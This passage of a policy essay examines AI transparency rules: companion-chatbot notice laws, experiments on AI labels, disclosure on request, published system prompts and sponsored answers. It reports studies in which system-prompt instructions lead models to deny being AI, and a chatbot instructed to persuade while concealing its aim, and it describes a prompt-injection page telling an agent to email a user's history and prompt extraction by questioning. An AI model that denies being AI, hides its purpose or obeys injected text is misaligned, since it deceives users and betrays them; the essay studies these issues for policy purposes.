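US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on these chatbots at the start of September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill in September that would make the state the thirteenth (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets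 pushback on invasiveness*, 2026). The total depends on what counts as a companion law, because Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, also list enacted chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

All twelve laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. They differ on how often the chatbot must repeat it or, in Oregon, suggest a break. Gluck and Fryc give these intervals:

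| Minimum frequency of reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every hour, for minors only | Hawaii |

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) puts Georgia in the first group instead. Most of the laws exempt customer service and shopping tools, so they usually wouldn't cover the travel agent.

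Washington's law requires the notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An adult who chats for two hours every evening would therefore see only the opening notice each time, however attached they became over the year.

Some legislators have already gone beyond notices. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a second law, which from 1 January bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. The banned behaviour includes flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Like the limits on credit card fees, the ban protects users even if they ignore every notice. But it is harder to define. Gluck told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined,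 which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

### What people learn from the notice

The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions about what a system produces, avoid relying on it too much, and calibrate their trust in it. In the last week of July, just before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

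In one experiment, 1,500 UK adults held a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw both, plus a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

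| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| Notice that it was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain notice made no meaningful difference, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. It also did not make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it.

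Afterwards, 97.8% of the second group remembered the notice, so, unlike licence agreements and permission lists, it didn't fail because people missed it. That figure slightly overstates how many noticed it, since 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also "remembered" one, but correcting for such guessing only lowers it to about 97%.

The notice failed to inform people because they already knew. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The five steps leave this out, because they assume that the user lacks the information to begin with. A notice can inform only the people who don't already know:

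people newly informed = all users × share who didn't know × share who notice

= 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.97 ≈ 19

These participants had signed up for online research, and a sample of children or very old people would probably include more who didn't know.

People learn more from labels on written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Only 31% of those told nothing thought the author was an AI, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label.

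The label informed about 64 people in every 100 but had no detectable effect on persuasion. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 either way. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it. Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label rather than a human one. But Gallegos and colleagues note that such ratings don't necessarily match how far an argument changes people's views. Their own experiment used dry, factual arguments, which may be convincing whoever writes them, and it called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some suspicion.

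A good label may not need to reduce persuasion. Learning that an AI wrote a sound argument gives a reader no reason to reject it. So the fall from about 13 points to 6.3 in the British experiment doesn't prove that the third group judged the policies better. Some of them may have dismissed accurate facts because they disliked the campaign's methods. But the group as a whole was more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. That was true, and the plain notice hadn't informed readers of it.

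The third group's card combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas real users could have read the card and left. And the effect may wear off once people have seen many such cards.

### The cost of admitting to AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann) reports thirteen experiments, which consistently found that people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as a statement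 that a human had reviewed the result, didn't prevent the loss of trust.

Trust fell further still when someone else exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. Someone who cares only about trust will keep quiet if:

chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure

Suppose disclosure lowers customers' trust in a firm by 18% and exposure would lower it by 27% (the second figure is invented). The firm then loses less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. Most firms would expect a much lower chance, so relying on voluntary disclosure would mostly reward the firms that say nothing. A legal duty adds a fine for silence and, if regulators enforce it, puts competitors in the same position. It doesn't remove the loss of trust, which Schilke and Reimann found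 whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Whether that loss of trust is a problem depends on how good the AI is. Students are right to trust the professor less if AI grades essays badly, but the notice has misled them if it grades well. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only trust.

Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, also measured learning in an experiment with 1,500 people. Those who knew from the start that an AI had generated a public health message retained 17% less of the information in it. A notice can therefore inform readers about who wrote a message while reducing what they learn from it. But readers who found out afterwards trusted the source much less.

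These studies probably have little relevance to the traveller, who chose an AI agent and so already knows it is one. They may matter more for the receptionist in Lisbon. If hotel staff take an AI's email less seriously than a guest's, travellers will prefer agents that pass as human, and companies will have a reason to supply them. The user and the provider would then both gain from breaking a rule that protects the receptionist, who never chose to deal with an agent.

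### Whether reminders help

Lawmakers who require reminders worry that people will forget they are talking to an AI, or come to depend on it as they would on a friend. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandated reminders are unlikely to reduce the risks much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. They also think reminders could make things worse for users who are already isolated. Someone who opens a companion app because they have nobody to talk to may not benefit from being reminded of that every three hours.

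This is an argument rather than a trial result. The British experiment supports the first half of it, since a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat didn't make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot. But those participants only exchanged a few messages about politics with an unfamiliar campaign's chatbot, so the result may not carry over to people who have confided in a named character for six months. There seems to be no good experimental evidence for or against the second half, the claim that reminders cause distress. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Such a study could randomise the reminders among regular users of a companion app and follow them for several months, though it would have been easier to run before twelve states passed their laws.

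Oregon's version differs slightly in that the chatbot must suggest a break to minors at least every three hours, Mayer Brown reports. A teenager can act on that suggestion, whereas "I am not human" doesn't supply the fourth and fifth of the five steps. It is unclear whether many teenagers would take the break.

### Answers on request

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, propose that AI systems state that they are AI whenever a user directly asks. They give several reasons for not relying on a fixed label. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can leave the label out, and a fraudster certainly will. A phone call has no screen to show it on. People also stop noticing labels that are always there. Disclosure on request also lets someone who enjoys role-play with an AI character stay in the story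 until they want to check.

The proposal separates questions about identity from questions about a role. An AI system must answer "Are you human?" truthfully, but a system playing a part may still answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because it can be both an AI and a tutor.

To find out whether existing systems already did this, the researchers asked six models 20 versions of the question in text, under 35 system prompts. They ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. Another model then classified the answers, and evasions counted as failures.

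With an ordinary system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models identified themselves as AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. It fell further when the prompt also forbade breaking character. When the prompt ordered the model not to say it was an AI, none of the six models disclosed it in more than 1.5% of tests. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the prompt still left the rate under hostile instructions below 25%. One of the two voice systems disclosed more often in speech than in text, while the other gave mixed results.

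All of these models are older than the ones companies now deploy, and the tests used single questions in English, so current rates could be quite different. Still, the results undercut the main argument for the proposal, which is that an answer on request is harder to remove than a label. One line in the system prompt removed the honest answer. This is also worse than removing a label, because users can see that a label is missing, but they can't tell a false "no, I'm Marcus, just a regular guy" from a true one or see the instruction behind it. Gausen and colleagues treat this as a problem for developers to fix through training, which would have to teach a model to disregard some of a deployer's instructions.

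The other weakness of disclosure on request is that users have to think to ask. Criminals have cloned the voices of people's relatives to demand ransoms, and a frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the voice is AI-generated. Gausen and colleagues accept this and want answers on request in addition to labels. The Commission's guidelines likewise require a notice at the start and disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature.

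One practical advantage of disclosure on request is that outsiders can check compliance in an afternoon or two, without access to the system prompt. A regulator or journalist can phone a hundred customer service lines, ask on each whether they are speaking to a human, and compare the answers with what the companies admit to using.

### Whether people are owed the fact

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still support the notice because people are entitled to know what they are talking to. Suppose a widow spends an hour telling a support line about her husband's death and learns a week later that she was talking to an AI. Even if she would have said the same things had she known, she has been wronged, and a finding that notices don't change behaviour doesn't refute that. Gallegos and colleagues come close to this view when they write that effects on persuasion shouldn't be the main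 reason for requiring labels.

I think this argument works for people who would otherwise be mistaken, such as the widow, the receptionist, and two-thirds of the readers of an unlabelled article.

The case for a notice is weaker when people already know they are dealing with an AI, and the exception for obvious cases reflects that. But even in those cases, a short label is easy to add, and if 2% of ten million users don't know, it could help 200,000 people.

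The same argument supports reminders much less strongly. Someone who has read the notice once has received the fact they were owed, so a rule that requires hourly reminders needs evidence that repetition helps.

It also supports more disclosure than Article 50 requires. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals a purpose, and a label that identifies only the source doesn't reveal that purpose. The traveller in the example knew from the start that the agent was an AI. If they were owed any fact about it, the strongest candidate is its instruction to put partner hotels first, which cost them €30.

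## Publishing the hidden instructions

The most direct way to tell the traveller about the preference for partner hotels would be to publish the system prompt that contains it. A few AI companies already publish their system prompts, which gives some idea of who reads them and what the prompts leave out.

### Who writes the instructions

Several parties write instructions for the same model, and developers train it to follow the highest-ranking instruction when two conflict. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls these layered instructions a "prompt stack". The model's developer sets the top rules, such as a ban on helping people make weapons, and nobody else can override them. A company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions below these. Users can often save standing preferences, such as a writing style, but these rank lowest.

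For example, a product's instructions might forbid content about real public figures. If a student asks for an essay about Taylor Swift, the model should refuse. The student sees the refusal but not the rule, and may wrongly conclude that the model can't write about her.

For an agent, the ranking also has to cover the text its tools return. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a web search returns a page with instructions to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model should ignore the page, because text from tools ranks below both the system prompt and the user's request.

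Companies in the stack often can't see each other's instructions. The booking company could publish all of its own without revealing the model developer's, which it may never have seen.

Prompts also change quickly, because a company can edit one without retraining the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first permitted some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, then within months prohibited graphic examples.

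### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, including earlier versions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the company doesn't publish those for Claude Code, its programming agent, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. These are the two products that are most clearly agents.

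Even the published prompts are incomplete. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 mentions a tool that lets the model end abusive conversations, but the one for Fable 5.1 doesn't. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, its reply included detailed rules for using it. According to the reply, these rules come from blocks of text that Anthropic adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Other blocks cover memory, web search and creating files. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a forum post about a leaked copy of the Fable 5 prompt, also describes 22 tool definitions.

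Specialists learn a lot from what Anthropic does publish. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the Fable 5 and 5.1 prompts and finds that Anthropic deleted a passage telling Claude not to encourage over-reliance or ask people to keep talking to it. The deletion could matter a lot to a lonely user. Breunig could only guess at the reason. The old rule may have made conversations end too abruptly or reduced how much people used the product.

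Published prompts occasionally reveal something about architecture too. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that a user may have chosen a Fable model, but a safety mechanism redirected their question to Opus 5. A user who wondered why the answers had changed could find the explanation there, although Anthropic had also announced the arrangement in a blog post.

### What readers learned from Grok's prompts

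In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were then among the few major AI companies to publish theirs. Most others keep their prompts confidential, and many instruct their models to refuse requests to reveal them.

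Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. The public repository showed xAI's attempts to correct its "Ask Grok" feature within a single week, as Neumann and colleagues document:

- On 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.
- On 12 July, it added a similar instruction back.
- On 15 July, it told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

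Someone following these edits could see that xAI was struggling to control the chatbot. The last edit also suggests that Grok had been basing some answers on its owner's opinions.

But the repository didn't contain the most important text. When xAI explained what had gone wrong, it quoted an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for this line in the history of the published prompts and couldn't find it, so even a user who had read every published version wouldn't have been warned by it. Publishing the prompts did let Willison detect the omission, because he could compare xAI's explanation with a public record.

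It's hard to say how many people read the prompts. xAI's GitHub page showed about 3,600 "stars", which work like bookmarks, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* later listed 4,135, but not everyone who reads a file stars it, and some people star files they haven't read. Still, GitHub's users are mostly programmers, and few people who ask Grok a question on X would think of looking there. Journalists did look, and reported that xAI had told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Most users who know anything about the prompts probably learned it from such reports.

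Publishing the instructions in May also didn't prevent the trouble in July. The threat of embarrassment can't deter a company from writing a bad instruction if the instruction never reaches the public file, or if the company doesn't foresee what the model will do with it.

### A proposal to publish specifications

Some advocates want Congress to require disclosure. In *AI Transparency*, a brief for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) criticize developers for sending chatbots hidden messages that can restrict topics and "nudge political framing". They cite evidence that most language models lean left on political tests.

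They propose a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a "system specification" covering the model's training objectives, intended values, policies on different kinds of content, known limitations, and changes made after the initial training. They don't ask for the text of the system prompt, so a developer could publish an accurate account of its general aims while leaving out the instruction that mattered to a particular user. The booking company probably wouldn't have to publish anything, because it isn't a large AI developer.

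Burtell and Mahmood expect disclosure to let customers switch to a model whose values they prefer, and to let courts compare a company's conduct with what its competitors have disclosed. A lawsuit needs only a lawyer to read the documents, whereas customers must complete all five steps, from noticing to acting, before they switch.

One of their examples shows that exposure can change a company's behavior without first informing many users. In August 2025 a whistleblower gave Reuters a 200-page internal document of rules for Meta's chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them, so children could benefit even if their parents never heard of the document. But this document was leaked, and a company that expected to publish its rules would probably word them more carefully.

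### What the US government asks its suppliers

The US government has some rules of its own, but they concern what federal agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply it in memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). When an agency invites offers for a language model, it must ask the vendor for four things:

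- a policy on acceptable uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

System prompts aren't on this list, and according to Neumann and colleagues, the cards usually omit them. The prompts appear in a second, optional tier. An agency that wants more assurance may ask about the developer's system prompts, tools for adding its own instructions, and any prompts a reseller has added. It may also ask for other evidence, such as bias test results.

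The vendor gives this information to the agency buying the model. OMB doesn't require anyone to publish it or show it to the civil servants who use the product. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. But it gives agencies some leverage, because they can make disclosure a condition of payment and end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

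*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the lack of minimum standards for the documents, which lets vendors give generic answers and evaluate themselves. Complaints also go to the vendor, which has a reason to play them down. These objections concern the agency's protection. The memorandum does even less for the public, since people outside government may not know which models an agency uses.

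In their policy search, Neumann and colleagues found no bill that would require companies to publish their system prompts to users. They found eight documents from Australia, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US that deal with system prompts in some detail. By their account, these documents direct information about prompts to buyers, testers or operators, or give security advice. For example, under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models give the system prompt to evaluators. The documents they discuss date from 2025, so there could be a more recent bill.

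### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people about their views on system prompts. The participants came from 19 countries, though more than half lived in the UK or the US. All had used conversational AI, and 44% used it at least daily. Only 11.9% had been unaware that system prompts existed, while 43.1% knew of them and 45% had suspected something of the kind.

The researchers explained system prompts, showed participants real examples from Claude and Grok, and asked whether they wanted to see such instructions. Of the participants, 67.9% said yes and another 21.1% said it depended on the situation, such as whether the AI was giving medical or financial advice. Together these make up the 89% who wanted some transparency. On average, participants chose 5.1 of ten reasons for transparency and 1.6 of ten reasons against it, although 72.5% accepted that publishing the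 instructions could create security risks.

Participants who wanted transparency chose 3.4 moments for it on average. The most popular were first use (59.8%), a visit to the settings (54.6%) and a system update (54.6%). For each moment they chose, they also picked a format. The full text accounted for 27.0% of these choices and a summary for 22.8%. Neumann and colleagues' overview presents these figures as shares of participants, but they are shares of 333 choices, and one person could choose different formats at different moments:

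| Moment | Times chosen | Full text | Summary of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 58 | 27.6% | 32.8% |
| Start of a new chat | 28 | 17.9% | 39.3% |
| Visit to the settings | 53 | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| System update | 53 | 17.0% | 15.1% |

People preferred the full text where they would go looking for it, and a summary where the full text would delay them. For updates, the most popular format was a notice of what had changed, at 28.3%. Among specific topics, participants were most interested in safety rules and response quality. Instructions about deployment and operation, which include the available tools, came last with 7.6% of selections. This result gives little reason to hope that users want to study an agent's architecture.

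Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured what people said they wanted. Agreeing to transparency in a survey takes little effort, and the researchers had just explained the subject and shown examples, which few people will have in mind when they open an app. As with privacy policies, far fewer people may open a prompt than say they want to see it.

Some people may be reassured that a prompt is available, as they are with contracts they never read, but their reassurance isn't evidence that publication would inform them. A company could get better evidence by putting a link to the prompt in its settings, counting how many people open it, and asking them a week later what they remember and whether they changed anything.

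### The time it takes to read a prompt

The length of a system prompt depends on how much of it a company publishes. Anthropic's published prompts averaged 11,714 characters in the collection that Neumann and colleagues assembled in July 2025, and xAI's averaged 3,212. HassanNejad, in *ReaLLM*, a student project on making prompts visible to users, puts Anthropic's system prompt at more than 10,000 words. The leaked Fable 5 prompt was about 120 kilobytes. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, reading them would take roughly this long:

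| Text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Average published xAI prompt, 2025 | 540 | 2 minutes |
| Average published Anthropic prompt, 2025 | 1,950 | 8 minutes |
| HassanNejad's figure for Anthropic | 10,000 | 42 minutes |
| Leaked Fable 5 prompt | 20,000 | 83 minutes |

Part of the leaked prompt consists of tool definitions written in code, which would take most people longer to read, if they could follow them at all.

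People spent about a minute on NameDrop's terms of service. In a minute, someone would read 240 words of a 10,000-word prompt, so if the line about partner hotels could be anywhere in the text, they would have about a 2.4% chance of reaching it. They would also have to start again when the company changed the prompt. Anthropic updated the prompt for its small Haiku 4.5 model after 95 days.

A user could ask an AI to read the prompt instead. Willison has another company's model summarise each change to Claude's prompts, partly because he worries that Claude's instructions might influence its own summary. A traveller could ask a rival's assistant whether the booking agent's prompt favours any hotels. This would cut the reading time to seconds, but the traveller would still have to suspect a problem, and the published prompt would have to include any instruction to favour particular hotels.

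### Whether the text predicts behaviour

A complete prompt could still mislead readers, because models don't always follow it. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on what system prompts can achieve and found contradictory results. In some studies, stating values or priorities in the prompt made unsafe answers less common. In others, models stopped following instructions in long conversations, or followed a lower-ranking instruction more reliably than a higher-ranking one. Small changes in wording or order could also alter the results.

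Even people who write a prompt struggle to predict its effects. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had people write system prompts for emotional-support chatbots and estimate traits such as empathy and flattery. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Some participants also saw a diagram that predicted the chatbot's traits from activity inside the model. It increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their prompts. The study used a small model and measured the traits from its internal activity, so people might do better at predicting what a current chatbot writes. But a traveller reading someone else's prompt would know less than these participants did about what the prompt was meant to do.

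These problems are serious for a regulator that treats wording as proof of safety. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn that such a regulator could be certifying a company's intentions. A developer could publish the instruction "be truthful" and train the model in ways that work against that instruction. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) likewise notes that models don't always behave according to the positions stated in their system prompts.

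The objection is weaker when a prompt contains something bad. If the booking company writes "put partner hotels first", the line is good evidence of what the company wanted, even if the agent obeys it only four times in five. The absence of such a line proves much less, because a preference for partner hotels could also come from training, the search tool or an instruction from the main agent to a subagent.

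The gap between text and behaviour may also be shrinking. The review covered papers from 2022 to 2025, and newer models seem to follow instructions more closely. Breunig noticed that Anthropic had removed a detailed rule about how many searches to make and instead asked the model to use as many as needed and no more. Anthropic may have made the change because the newer model had followed the suggested numbers too literally.

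### Incomplete prompts and trade secrets

HassanNejad asks how users could verify that a published prompt is complete, and suggests that partial disclosure could be worse than none. In the case of the missing Grok line, someone who trusted the repository would have been more confident than someone who had never heard of it, but no better informed about that instruction.

Outsiders can partly check whether the published instructions are the real ones. Researchers can often extract a model's prompt by asking it well-chosen questions, then compare the result with the published version. But the model's output may include made-up lines or omit real ones, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the company hid something. A regulator with access to the company's servers could compare the published text with what the model receives.

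Companies also argue that publication would help attackers find ways around safety instructions. This is a real risk, and a company may have good reason to withhold details such as how it detects fraud. But secrecy protects popular products less than it seems to, since attackers can often extract the prompt. One public collection of prompts from AI tools, some of them leaked, had 65,900 stars on GitHub by July 2025, many times more than xAI's official repository. Keeping such a prompt secret mostly hides it from ordinary customers, who won't try to extract it.

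Competitors could also copy a prompt that took months to refine. Anthropic and xAI have accepted this risk for their chatbots, but a small company whose product is mainly a good prompt has more to lose. A broad exemption for trade secrets could let the booking company withhold the line that travellers most need to see, because it would probably consider its arrangement with partner hotels commercially sensitive. A narrower rule could let companies withhold technical methods but not instructions that favour a seller or advertiser.

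### Comparing the alternatives

Companies don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each of the main options suits a different reader:

| Form | Most useful to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Researchers, journalists and competitors | Long, and possibly incomplete |
| Summary | Users who want a quick overview | The company decides what to mention |
| Change log | People who follow the product over time | Doesn't show what a change did to behaviour |
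| Tests of behaviour | Regulators and reviewers | Cost, and results that expire when the product changes |

Summaries fit what many survey participants asked for, but they can easily become advertising. Neumann, Pi and Singh suggest a "Prompt Quick Guide", and their example has the AI explain that its prompt tells it to prioritise safety and accuracy. The booking company could truthfully publish the same summary without mentioning partner hotels. A rule on summaries would have to specify which questions they must answer, such as whether any instruction favours the company's partners over the user.

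Change logs save experts time because a reader who knows the old prompt needs to look only at what the company added or deleted. Breunig found the missing passage on over-reliance this way. Neumann and colleagues also want companies to record who approved each change and why. Breunig would then have had an official explanation to examine, although it might not have been honest.

Tests come closest to what matters to the traveller, and they work best in combination with the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent puts a partner hotel first in 85% of test bookings. An outsider can't tell from this whether the company rigged the ranking or simply has good partners. A tester who can remove the line and repeat the bookings can measure its effect:

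effect of the line = share with a partner hotel first − the same share without the line

= 85% − 30% = 55 percentage points

With the published text, the tester knows which line to remove and can test how much that line matters. If the share had stayed at 85%, the tester would know to look for the source of the preference elsewhere, such as in the search tool.

Publishing an agent's prompt informs users only if the published text matches the prompt the agent is running. Willison recommended that xAI's repository update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. This would prevent accidental omissions, though not deliberate ones.

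## Sponsored answers and conflicts of interest

Most of an agent's system prompt is of little use to someone booking a hotel, but they would want to know about an instruction to favor partner hotels if it made them pay €30 more. A law could require companies to disclose only who pays to influence an agent's answers.

### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

The US House of Representatives bill, in its text of 11 August 2026, takes this approach. It applies when a "commercial arrangement" influences what an AI tool tells a user. The arrangement can be an exchange of money, data, preferential access or anything else of value. A company would have to disclose when a response:

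- mentions or recommends a product because of such an arrangement, even if the user didn't ask for a recommendation
- gives general advice that an arrangement has influenced, for example by ranking one brand higher or leaving another out
- draws on a system prompt, reference material or training data that a third party supplied or paid for under an arrangement
- contains an affiliate link or referral code, which typically earns the company money when the user buys something.

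These triggers depend on what influenced the answer, not on where the influence sits in the system. If the booking company moved its preference for partner hotels from the system prompt to its search software, it would still have to disclose the commission, whereas rules that cover only prompts would miss the preference.

The notice must be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and on screen no later than the sponsored content. It must name the kind of relationship, such as a paid promotion, and stay attached if the user saves or shares the conversation. A voice assistant must not read the notice more quietly than the rest of the answer.

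But the company wouldn't have to state how much the relationship costs the user. A "Paid partner" label beside the €410 hotel would probably satisfy the bill, even though the traveller still wouldn't know about the €380 room. The clause on omissions doesn't clearly cover this case, because it concerns general advice, not requests to find a product. A price comparison like the one in the payday loan experiment would probably help the traveller more than the label.

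The timing rule also fits chatbots better than agents. The notice has to appear with or before the "display" of the sponsored content. If the traveller has let the agent book without asking, the first thing displayed may be the confirmation, so a notice shown with it would come after the payment.

Under the bill, users could ask whether any answer in the conversation was subject to a commercial arrangement, and companies couldn't instruct an AI to deny one. Companies would also have to keep an internal register of all such arrangements, updated in real time. Users wouldn't see this register, but it would be useful to an investigator.

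The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the rules against any company whose tool has more than 50,000 monthly users. Injured users could also sue for their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the $1,000 if the company acted knowingly. If hiding a commission earns a company $10 per booking, damages of $1,000 would make hiding it unprofitable once more than 1 in 100 affected customers sued and won, but few customers would find out that they had a case.

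### Advertising labels in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. People on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see them. Free users can switch them off, but then get fewer messages and features.

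OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a strict separation between adverts and answers. A labelled advert appears below the answer. A separate system chooses it based on the conversation and the advertisers' bids. Advertisers can't alter or rank what ChatGPT writes, and by default the model has no access to the advert. OpenAI keeps adverts away from conversations about health and politics.

If the separation works as OpenAI describes, the label only has to mark a box that looks different from the answer, and a user who ignores the box loses nothing. But the travel agent's partner hotel is the answer itself, with no unsponsored recommendation next to it that the user could choose instead. A label also can't prove that the ad and the answer are separate, so a user who sees "Ad" on the box has to trust OpenAI that the text above it is independent.

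In June 2026 OpenAI changed the label on ChatGPT adverts from "Sponsored" at the top left to "Ad" on the right, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported. "Ad" is the plainer word, but its new position could make the label easier or harder to notice. Only a test would show which, and OpenAI is best placed to run one.

Google has placed adverts marked "Sponsored" within the AI summaries in its search results, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising.

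In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking the sponsoring business's advert. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that the company marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. From the label, a user can learn that a hotel chain's agent represents the chain, much like a salesperson in a shop, but not which of its answers leave out a cheaper hotel.

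### Whether people recognise the advert

Studies of *native advertising*, which imitates the articles or posts around it, are discouraging. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed 242 adults an advert written like a news story, with a label whose wording and position varied. Only about 7% recognised it as advertising. The words "advertising" and "sponsored" worked better than vaguer phrases, and people noticed a label in the middle of the page more often than one at the top.

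These figures are more relevant to a sponsored recommendation inside a chatbot's answer than to a separate box under it, where they probably don't apply. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked product adverts into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. When they wanted to change their advertising settings, they tended to ask the chatbot instead of clicking on the disclosure.

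That last result lends some support to the House bill's right to ask, since people seem to look to the conversation for answers about adverts. But someone has to suspect an advert before asking about it, and most of these participants wouldn't have suspected one.

### When the adviser confesses

People can notice and understand a conflict of interest and still end up worse off. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins and paid them for accuracy. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it up close.

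The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. The second group had a conflict of interest, like a booking company that earns commission. Only some guessers learned how their adviser was paid.

| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's average suggestion |
|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | about $16 |
| From high guesses, undisclosed | about $20 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | about $24 |

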